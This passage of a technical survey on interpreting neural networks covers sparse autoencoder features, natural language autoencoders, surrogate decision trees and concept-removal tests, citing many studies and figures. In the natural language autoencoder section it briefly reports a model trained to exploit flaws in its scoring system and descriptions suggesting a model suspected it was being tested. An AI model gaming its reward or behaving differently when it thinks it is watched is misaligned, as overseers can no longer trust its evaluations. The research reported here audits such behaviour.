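Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, whether or not anyone can understand the features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress that interpretability has to be established afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A person can do this for a few dozen features but not for 73,728.

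Korznikov and colleagues used a common automatic procedure to describe 200 randomly chosen features and score the descriptions. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages with the highest values and prompted it for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then collected 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 that do not. A second copy of the model, given only the description, predicted which of these passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.50. Their fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

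This tests the name on new text, but half of that text activates the feature, far more than in ordinary use. As with the "buffet" neuron, most passages that fit a rare feature's name may therefore not activate the feature, even if the name scores well. Šekrst and Geld add that a name can also score well when it describes only something correlated with what the feature represents, and such a name may fail as soon as the data change.

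#### Matching features to existing knowledge

A name from an ontology would have a fixed definition and would let a reasoner use the feature. Concept induction could be used to search for such a name, as it is for neurons. For feature 3, the search might return "has a passenger car and no reinforced car", which includes an exception that the name "passenger car" leaves out. But this expression is still only a hypothesis about the feature, and the ontology's axioms need not hold between features.

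Some methods rely on a small annotated vocabulary. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, first find the smallest sets of image regions that keep a classifier's score at 90% or more of its original value when the rest of the image is blurred. They then name these regions by matching them to similar pictures in which people have marked parts such as "head" and "wing". The transferred names were correct for 84% of segments on average. For language models, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a program that derives a direction from each candidate name and compares that direction with an activation. To check that the ranking of names depends on the activation, the researchers replace the activation with one from another text.

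A graph can also be built from the features themselves. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that occur together or influence one another across layers, and labels the links afterwards. Such a graph describes relations inside the model, whereas an ordinary knowledge graph records facts about the world, so a link between "wagon" and "circle" does not mean that wagons contain circles.

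### Do the same features come back?

Training starts from random weights, so researchers can train several autoencoders on the same activations and check whether they find the same features. Features are usually compared by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows how often features had a match in another run.

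| Study | Number of features | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| | 32,768 | 54.5% |

Paulo and Belrose (2025) obtained the first result on a layer of Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. The figures in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggest that autoencoder size explains much of the disagreement, although the studies also differ in their models and matching rules.

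Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The names of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9%, against 11.3% for stable features). GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their names alone with 88% accuracy.

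Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not random noise, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, one can describe any position on a map by north and east or by north-east and north-west. Two runs could therefore give a user different named explanations of the same activation, with no basis in the network for preferring either.

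### How much the features capture

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a network's activations always loses some information. Korznikov and colleagues report an explained variance of 0.85 for an autoencoder with 160 active features, so 15% of the variation between activations is missing. Even small losses can affect the network's behaviour. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

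An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a network's activations without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. People are most likely to leave rare concepts off a list, so this result weakens the main argument for extracting concepts without one.

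The same researchers also trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

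The comparison is only limited evidence against sparse autoencoders. In the mildest version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature hardly fell, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders as such.

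In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features still received plausible names. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a feature can respond to a particular word and be named accurately. A high naming score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the concept, and researchers need to compare it with the score for a random network.

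Simple probes are hard to beat when the analyst already knows which concept to look for. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect concepts from scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled examples, where ready-made sparse autoencoder features should help. Adding these features to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. This is evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts, but it provides little information about their value for finding concepts the analyst had not considered.

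Madsen and colleagues object that a feature may help rebuild an activation without being a causal unit of the computation. Interventions have answered this objection in some cases. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature named "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The features came from a network that is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the model's computation across layers. The changed answer is much better evidence for the feature's name than a prediction score, but each analysis takes a lot of human work.

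### Letting a language model describe the activation

Newer methods have a language model describe activations in words, without a list of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces the activations to a few concepts, and a decoder uses only those concepts to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The researchers could check the answers against what the model then did, and the decoder did better than asking the model directly.

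A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description in four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer receives a higher reward when the prediction is closer to the original activation.

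The verbalizer writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both copies on texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had summarised when prompted to imagine what a model reading them would be thinking. The finished systems for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance.

#### Checks by intervention and other evidence

In one of several checks on individual descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about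 half the time.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the answer began. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A fixed list of concepts would probably not have included "Russian speaker".

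They also found descriptions in which the model seemed to suspect that it was being tested. These became rarer when the prompts were more realistic, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, so the result does not establish that the model believed it was being tested.

In a larger test, AI agents had to discover why a model misbehaved. The researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

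#### Whether the descriptions are true

A good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this is different from describing it correctly. A serial number can identify a train without describing its wagons. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates the problem on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers started one system with ordinary summaries and another with deliberately false ones. Although 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the first (70%). Both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may give the reconstructor much of the information it needs.

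*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. From these systems' descriptions alone, a language model could answer questions about the original texts, such as their topic and tense, with 79–86% accuracy. Yet the texts contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions. For a text stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly indicated that the text was about a real name but gave three wrong names.

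Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. They studied different models, so both may be right, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur at neighbouring words. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to removing noise from an activation using the description. This limited the growth in false claims and kept most of the gain in useful information.

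A description of a model's activations may be true without being based on them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that systems can pass common tests without access to the model's internals, and that descriptions often reflect the describing model's world knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for facts that the model under study could not report itself. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The activations must therefore contain information that the model does not use when someone asks it directly.

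Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Their results were less encouraging for explaining why a model gives a particular answer. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a mark next to one option had always been correct, then moved the mark to a wrong option. By removing the mark, they could tell whether it had caused a wrong answer. The ability to tell from a description whether the mark was the cause stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations,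 including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a reader with only the transcript.

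## Fitting a readable model to inputs and outputs

When an auditor can only submit inputs to a network and record its outputs, a program can still fit a surrogate model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, to those records. Background knowledge provides the terms the surrogate uses to describe the inputs, and sometimes also influences which terms the program prefers.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

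*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. The tree sorts inputs by a series of tests, called splits, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Trepan first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then adds one split at a time, choosing the one that best separates inputs to which the network gives different answers.

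Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples as the tree grows, because each split divides them into smaller groups. Trepan avoids this by creating new inputs. Suppose a version of the type A network takes a list of features instead of a picture, and only 12 training examples have a passenger car but no reinforced car. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for each split, so Trepan would generate 988 more trains that meet both conditions and have the network classify them. It draws the other features at random, according to how common each one is in the training data. Because it draws them separately, some of these trains may be impossible, such as an empty train with a freight wagon, but the network's answers for them still influence the tree.

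A split can combine several features, as in "at least two of passenger car, reinforced car and long wagon". This makes the tree shorter, but each split takes longer to read. Trepan ends a branch when it can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer. It stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

### Computing fidelity

Suppose an analyst tests a small decision tree on 1,000 new trains. The tree classifies a train as "type A" if it has both a passenger car and a reinforced car, and as "not type A" otherwise.

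| Kind of train | Number | Network answers "type A" | Tree's answer | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car and reinforced car | 300 | 297 | Type A | 297 |
| Passenger car, no reinforced car | 250 | 5 | Not type A | 245 |
| No passenger car, but loaded | 350 | 4 | Not type A | 346 |
| Empty | 100 | 98 | Not type A | 2 |

The tree and the network agree on 890 trains, so fidelity is 89.0%. For comparison, a tree with no splits, which would always output "not type A", would reach 59.6%.

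To decide which branch to extend next, Trepan estimates

priority = share of inputs that reach the branch · (1 − fidelity in the branch)

The branch for trains without a passenger car receives 450 trains and agrees with the network on 348, so its priority is 0.45 · (1 − 348/450) = 0.102. The other two branches have priorities of 0.005 and 0.003. Trepan therefore extends the first branch, and splitting it into empty and loaded trains raises fidelity to 98.6%.

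Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters in DNA, finding protein-coding regions in DNA, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. The last column of the table is calculated from their results. When a task has only two classes, either the network or the tree must be right whenever they disagree, so the accuracies and the fidelity determine how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats.

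| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes repeated by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding regions | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The promoter tree would be little help to someone investigating the network's errors, because it correctly classifies most of the cases the network gets wrong. All four trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller: for protein-coding regions, Trepan's trees averaged 10 splits and C4.5's averaged 155.

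### Preferring general concepts

A tree with high fidelity can still be hard to follow if it splits on unfamiliar features. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues expected people to understand general concepts more easily than specific ones (*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, 2021). Their algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, therefore uses an ontology to favour features that correspond to general concepts.

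It starts from the information gain IG, which measures how much a split on feature *X* reduces the mixture of answers in a set of examples *S*:

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) · H(Sⱼ)

*H* is the entropy, which is 0 if the network gives all the examples the same answer and 1 if two answers are equally common. The sets Sⱼ are the groups into which the split divides *S*. Trepan Reloaded then reduces the gain according to the feature's information content IC, which is higher for more specific concepts:

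IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X, S)

The concepts under *X* include *X* itself and the empty class. In a published excerpt from the loan ontology, which has 13 concepts by this count, "gender" has four under it: itself, "male", "female" and the empty class. Its gain is multiplied by log 4 / log 13 = 0.54. A concept with only itself and the empty class under it has a multiplier of log 2 / log 13 = 0.27. Suppose "married" is such a concept and has a gain of 0.30, while "gender" has a gain of 0.20. The modified gains are 0.08 for "married" and 0.11 for "gender", so the tree splits on "gender", although "married" separates the network's answers better.

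A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a modified gain of zero, so the tree can't use it. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree could not show whether the network relied on either. In the published example, the tree splits on gender first. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that such trees can help detect discrimination, but the algorithm favours gender partly because of its place in the ontology. The first split is therefore poor evidence that gender matters most to the network.

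The researchers trained one network on the Cleveland heart disease data and another on a public set of loan applications. They wrote an ontology with 29 classes for the heart disease data and one with 28 classes for the loan data.

| | Heart disease | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 94.65% | 85.98% |
| Accuracy, Trepan | 86.02% | 82.43% |
| Accuracy, Trepan Reloaded | 82.80% | 80.87% |
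| Fidelity, Trepan | 89.25% | 92.75% |
| Fidelity, Trepan Reloaded | 88.17% | 92.64% |

The ontology hardly reduced fidelity. For the heart trees, it fell from 89.25% to 88.17%, apparently a difference of one patient, since both percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients in a test set of 93. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues argued in *TREPAN Reloaded* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, that the gain in understanding more than justifies such a loss, since perfect fidelity would require keeping the unreadable network.

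### Testing the trees on people

To measure this gain, Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 volunteers among students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 28 had a doctorate and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. In an online survey, 34 participants saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. Each topic had three pairs of trees, one small (up to 10 splits), one medium (11 to 20) and one large (21 to 30). Each pair had one tree from each algorithm, and participants did not know which algorithm had produced which tree.

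In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a described case. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, such as that education can affect the decision for a female applicant. In the empowerment task, they named an action, if there was one, that would change an unfavourable decision. They also rated how easy the trees were to understand, from 1 to 5.

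| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| | Ease of understanding | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28 s | 21 s |
| | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants were also more confident in their answers with the ontology trees. When they compared paired trees side by side, they found the small and medium ontology trees easier to understand, but for large trees the preference was clear only for loans. The gain in correct answers on the empowerment task was also clear only for loans.

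The trees from Trepan Reloaded were slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage in classification and inspection remained when the researchers accounted for this. However, the study used only six pairs of trees, so peculiarities of individual trees could explain part of the difference. It also can't show whether people benefited from the general concepts or from the omission of features missing from the ontology.

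More importantly, the questions were about the trees, not the networks. A participant who inspects the ontology tree for loans and answers that education has no effect is right about the tree. But if the network uses education, the participant now has a false belief about the network and is more confident in it.

### Class expressions from a network's outputs

Concept induction, which others later used to name neurons, can also describe the inputs for which a network gives a certain answer. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, proposed using inputs that get that answer as positive examples and other inputs as negative ones. The ontology can shorten the resulting description. For example, if two rules differ only in that one mentions oaks and the other maples, a single rule about trees can replace both.

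Sarker and colleagues first tried this on three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. People had already listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers linked those objects to the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which covers about 25,000 general terms. DL-Learner returned ten expressions for the outdoor pictures.

| Kind of expression | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Contains a labelled object | Window, road, building |
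| Contains something from a more general class | Roadway, land transitway, transitway, land area, self-connected object |
| Does not contain an object | No floor, no ceiling |

A self-connected object is one that does not consist of separate parts. The box in one of the indoor pictures should also fit this definition, so the expression presumably worked only because the knowledge base did not classify the box as self-connected.

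In another test, the expression for pictures of markets was "contains a sentient agent", since all of them showed people. One of the warehouse pictures used as negative examples showed a man driving a forklift truck, but the annotations did not mention him, so the expression fitted the annotations but not the pictures. Sarker and colleagues see this as a benefit, since a person reading the explanation may notice such an omission and correct the decision.

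In these tests, the researchers used the scene labels that came with the pictures in place of a real network's outputs. The tests therefore show that the search can find short expressions, but they don't measure fidelity.

### Rules as queries over a knowledge graph

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) starts with an explanation dataset, a collection of typical inputs described in a knowledge graph. The analyst runs these inputs through the network, and a program searches for queries whose results are inputs that the network assigns to a given class. For type A, one such query would be:

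Find every x such that x has y, y is a passenger car, x has z, and z is a reinforced car.

Read as a rule, the query means that the network classifies a train as type A if the train has a passenger car and a reinforced car. Suppose the explanation dataset contains 200 trains, and the network classifies 80 of them as type A. If the query returns 60 trains, all among the 80, the rule has no exceptions in this dataset and covers 75% of the network's type A answers.

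The other 20 might be empty trains. A query of this simple form can require that certain wagons exist, but not that all the wagons are empty. It can find these trains only if the ontology has a class for them, such as "empty train", and the facts let a reasoner assign trains to it.

Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues developed the search further in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*. One way to find a query is to merge the descriptions of positive examples, keeping only what they share. If one train has a long passenger car and a long reinforced car, and another has a short passenger car and a short reinforced car, the merged query requires a passenger car and a reinforced car of any length. The published code, ails-lab's *KGRules-H*, offers two ways of merging and supports three test datasets: handwritten digits, computer-generated scenes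 of simple objects, and mushrooms. The mushroom data comes with named properties, but the digits and scenes are images, so someone has to describe them first.

### Who describes the inputs

The loan network receives columns with names such as "married", which a researcher can link directly to classes in an ontology. The original type A network receives pixels, and a tree that split on the brightness of individual pixels would be unreadable. The surrogate therefore needs a second description of each picture, which the network never receives.

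The program that draws the train pictures can also supply their descriptions, but people or other software have to describe photographs and recordings. Liartis and colleagues gave the example of a network that makes a diagnosis from the sound of a cough, where an expert labels the recordings as "dry cough", "loose cough" and so on. A reviewer for the Semantic Web Journal questioned the motivation for this, since the labels come from the expert rather than the network's input. The resulting rules would connect the expert's judgement to the network's diagnosis, but would not show which sounds the network responds to.

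Using software to produce the descriptions raises a similar objection, that one black box then explains another. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) responds that every explanation translates something complex into simpler terms that the user already understands or trusts, so well-tested annotation software can be acceptable. This is reasonable if the software's errors are rare and unrelated to the network's. But if both systems mistake squares for circles, the rule about passenger cars will seem to fit the network perfectly, and the shared mistake will stay hidden.

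With a fixed set of described inputs, Trepan also can't create more examples where they are scarce, which is one of its strengths. To create them for a network that takes pictures as input, the analyst must turn new descriptions into pictures. A drawing program can do this for trains, but for photographs the analyst usually has to edit existing ones.

### What agreement leaves open

A surrogate's measured fidelity applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the 1,000 trains had included no empty ones, the tree with two splits would have agreed with the network on 888 of 900 trains, or 98.7%, instead of 89.0%, even though both models were the same. An auditor who tests a surrogate on this year's loan applications doesn't know its fidelity on next year's.

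An ontology can help by making the queries more realistic. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, which Panigutti and colleagues introduced in 2020 to explain individual predictions about patients' next visits. It uses an ontology of diseases to find patients with similar histories, varies their records and fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs. Surrogates made this way can have higher fidelity than those based on purely random variations.

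Individual rules can also fail outside the sample. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) studies rules that explain unfavourable decisions. It calls a rule globally consistent if every possible input that satisfies it gets the unfavourable decision, and finds that rules from two earlier methods, Anchor and MinSetCover, often fail this test. A rule that fixes every feature at the applicant's own value always passes, but with 20 features it has 40 conditions (a lower and an upper limit for each) and covers only applicants with identical values. Removing conditions makes the rule more readable and more general, but increases the risk of exceptions.

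Trees involve a similar compromise between size and fidelity. Craven and Shavlik warn that some networks may require very large trees for high fidelity. In the study by Confalonieri and colleagues, people made more mistakes with more complex trees, so a larger tree may describe the network better but leave readers with a less accurate idea of it.

Several different explanations of the same network can have high fidelity. The two algorithms produced loan trees with almost equal fidelity, although only one of them could use credit history. All ten warehouse expressions fitted the same six pictures. More examples, such as a picture of an outdoor warehouse without windows, would eliminate some of the expressions.

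Other differences would remain however many inputs the analyst submitted. One tree can test for a passenger car first and then for a reinforced car, while another tests in the opposite order. Both give the same answer for every possible train, so no query can distinguish them, yet readers tend to take the first split as the most important. The network itself might detect the two cars in either order, or both at once. The analyst therefore cannot tell from outputs alone how the network reached an answer. An owner who wants to hide how a system reaches its answers can also make such explanations misleading.

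For some purposes, however, an account of behaviour is enough. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that many data-mining researchers want to explain decisions even without understanding how the system works internally. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk of reoffending and whose workings are secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what people later did, and found that among people who did not reoffend, it had classified Black people as high risk twice as often as white people. The journalists did not need access to the model's internals to find this, but a developer who wanted to correct the disparity would still have to find out which inputs or inner features produced it.

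## Changing a concept in the input and watching the output

A surrogate can show which concepts accompany a network's answers. An analyst can test whether an answer depends on a concept by changing that concept in the input, leaving the rest alone, and comparing the network's answers to both versions. This needs no more access than fitting a decision tree does, and it is the black-box counterpart of changing activations in inner layers.

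### Intervention and correlation

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 train pictures, half of them with a passenger car. The network classifies 400 of the 500 trains with a passenger car as type A, but only 100 of the 500 without one, so the concept looks important. The auditor then edits the 500 passenger-car pictures, turning every circle into a square, which makes each passenger car a freight wagon. The network still classifies 390 of them as type A. The circles evidently have little effect on its output, which may instead depend on a dark background that is common behind passenger cars.

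Researchers who study causality mark an intervention with "do":

P(type A | no passenger car) = 100/500 = 20%

P(type A | do(no passenger car)) = 390/500 = 78%

The 20% is for trains that never had a passenger car, and the 78% is for trains whose passenger cars the auditor changed. Bjøru and colleagues explain that intervening on a concept breaks its link to its usual causes.

### OCCAM

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated such tests for image classifiers by removing one concept at a time. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts pictures, lists the concepts it finds in a picture, without a fixed vocabulary. SAM 3, a segmentation model, then marks the region that matches each name, and the program drops any name for which it finds no region. An inpainting model called LaMa erases the region and fills the gap with plausible surroundings. Finally, the classifier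 receives the edited picture, and the program records how far the score of the original answer falls:

contribution of k = f(x) − f(x without k)

Here *f* is the score of the class that the network chose for the unedited picture *x*. Suppose the type A network gives a score of 0.90 to a train with a passenger car, a reinforced car and a freight wagon, standing in front of a tree.

| Removed | New score | Contribution | Relative drop |
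|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.18 | 0.72 | 80% |
| Double walls | 0.27 | 0.63 | 70% |
| Tree | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0% |

The contributions of the circle and the double walls are not shares of the score. They add up to 1.35, more than the whole score, because the score depends on having both. The relative drop is the contribution divided by the original score, with negative values set to zero. It averages 50% here.

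OCCAM stores each removal in a knowledge graph, as a node linked to the picture and the concept. The node holds the contribution, the marked region and the edited picture. A query can average a concept's contributions over all pictures of a class, and a language model turns the results into a report. Russo and colleagues call this graph an ontology and use a reasoner to check the record-keeping, for instance that each removal belongs to a picture and a concept. But the graph does not define any class in the way the train ontology defines type A.

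In a published excerpt about macaws, the report lists "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" as the most influential concepts. SAM 3 probably marked the whole bird for most of these names, so the program ran nearly the same experiment several times. The network predictably fails to recognize a macaw once the bird is removed, so the finding that removing the beak or the eye had little effect is more informative.

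#### Comparison with white-box methods

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which uses a network's activations to locate concepts. They removed the regions each method marked in 15,380 pictures from Broden, a collection with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. The table gives the relative drops in per cent.

| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
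|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| ResNet18 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 87.8 | 95.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 87.0 | 96.2 |

OCCAM also found a usable region in 99.6% of pictures, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. However, these measures do not adjust for region size, and the researchers excluded only regions covering at least 99% of the picture. Erasing most of a picture lowers almost any score. The largest drop also tends to grow with the number of concepts a method tries.

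The researchers used ImageNet-S, which has outlines of the main objects, to test whether the methods mark the right place. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the marked region matches the outline well enough.

| Network | OCCAM | CE-FAM | WWW | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

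CE-FAM outperforms OCCAM on two of the three networks. OCCAM's results barely vary between networks because its regions come from SAM 3, which has no connection to the classifier, so the comparison mainly measures how well SAM 3 finds objects. The comparison was also not strictly black-box, because for this test alone the researchers weighted the regions with a heat map computed from the classifier's gradients.

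Another experiment removed up to three influential concepts at once from pictures given to five models that match images with text. Accuracy fell from 64–78% to 22–29% after one removal and to 7–14% after three. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of this fall is due to the concepts. The influential concepts for volleyball pictures included "hair", "smiling faces" and, for one model, "youth". To remove "youth", the program presumably erased a young player, since youth is not an object with an outline. The program always tests the loss of a region, although the concept's name can suggest something narrower.

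Thirty people recruited online also rated reports on five classes. Reports based on the knowledge graph averaged 4.70 out of 5, and those based on the same results in plain text averaged 4.55. The raters judged how well a report fitted a set of pictures, so their ratings are not evidence that the reports describe the classifier correctly.

### Counterfactuals guided by a knowledge graph

A program can also search for the smallest change that would alter the answer, called a counterfactual explanation, instead of removing each concept in turn. If the change is measured in pixels, it may be too small for anyone to see, so it alters the network's answer without explaining anything to a user. *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures the change in concepts, using a class hierarchy.

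In one example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. Replacing one concept with another carries a penalty of one point for each step between them, so the penalty is 2 for cat to dog (cat, mammal, dog) and 4 for cat to ant. The penalty for adding or deleting a concept is its distance from the most general class, which contains everything, so it is 3 for adding a cat and 1 for adding an unspecified animal. Users can change the penalty for individual steps, for example to penalize unrealistic changes more heavily.

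The program needs a collection of pictures with listed concepts. It runs the classifier on all of them and calculates for each pair

significance = difference in the classifier's output / cost of turning one list of concepts into the other

If two pictures differ only by a cat and their "bedroom" scores differ by 0.6, the significance is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The program gives each link between pictures a length of 1 divided by its significance, here 5, and looks for the chain with the smallest total length from the given picture to any picture in the desired class. The explanation is the list of concept changes along that chain.

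Filandrianos and colleagues tested this on a classifier with a known fault. One class of pictures shows a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube was always grey in the training pictures. The classifier was 99% accurate on pictures that kept this pattern but did badly on this class when the cube's colour varied. When the researchers added up the changes needed to move pictures into the class, "grey" and "large grey cube" were among the most frequent additions, which revealed the fault.

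In ordinary photographs, adding a child to a bedroom changed the classifier's label to "playhouse", and adding a cat changed it to "veterinarian's office". Both resulting pictures still showed bedrooms, so the new labels were wrong. To get the label "computer room", the program often added people but never computers. The researchers first suspected a bug, then found that most photographs classified as computer rooms showed people at work and no computers.

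*Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos et al., 2023) extended the approach to knowledge graphs, where relations between objects also count. Finding the smallest edit between two graphs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The method compares two existing pictures and, as the paper acknowledges, never gives the classifier an edited one. The picture with the child may also contain toys that nobody listed. "Add a child" is therefore a hypothesis drawn from a correlation, and its quality depends on which pictures are in the collection and how completely people have described them.

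To test the hypothesis, someone has to add a child to the original bedroom image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator that lets users switch named concepts on and off. On benchmarks that include celebrity portraits, it changed predictions at least as often as earlier generators and distorted the pictures less. A classifier within the generator guides the edits, so an auditor would still have to run the new picture through the network under study. The generator also preserves correlations between features, which makes the pictures more natural but means that one switch may change several concepts.

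### Unnatural pictures

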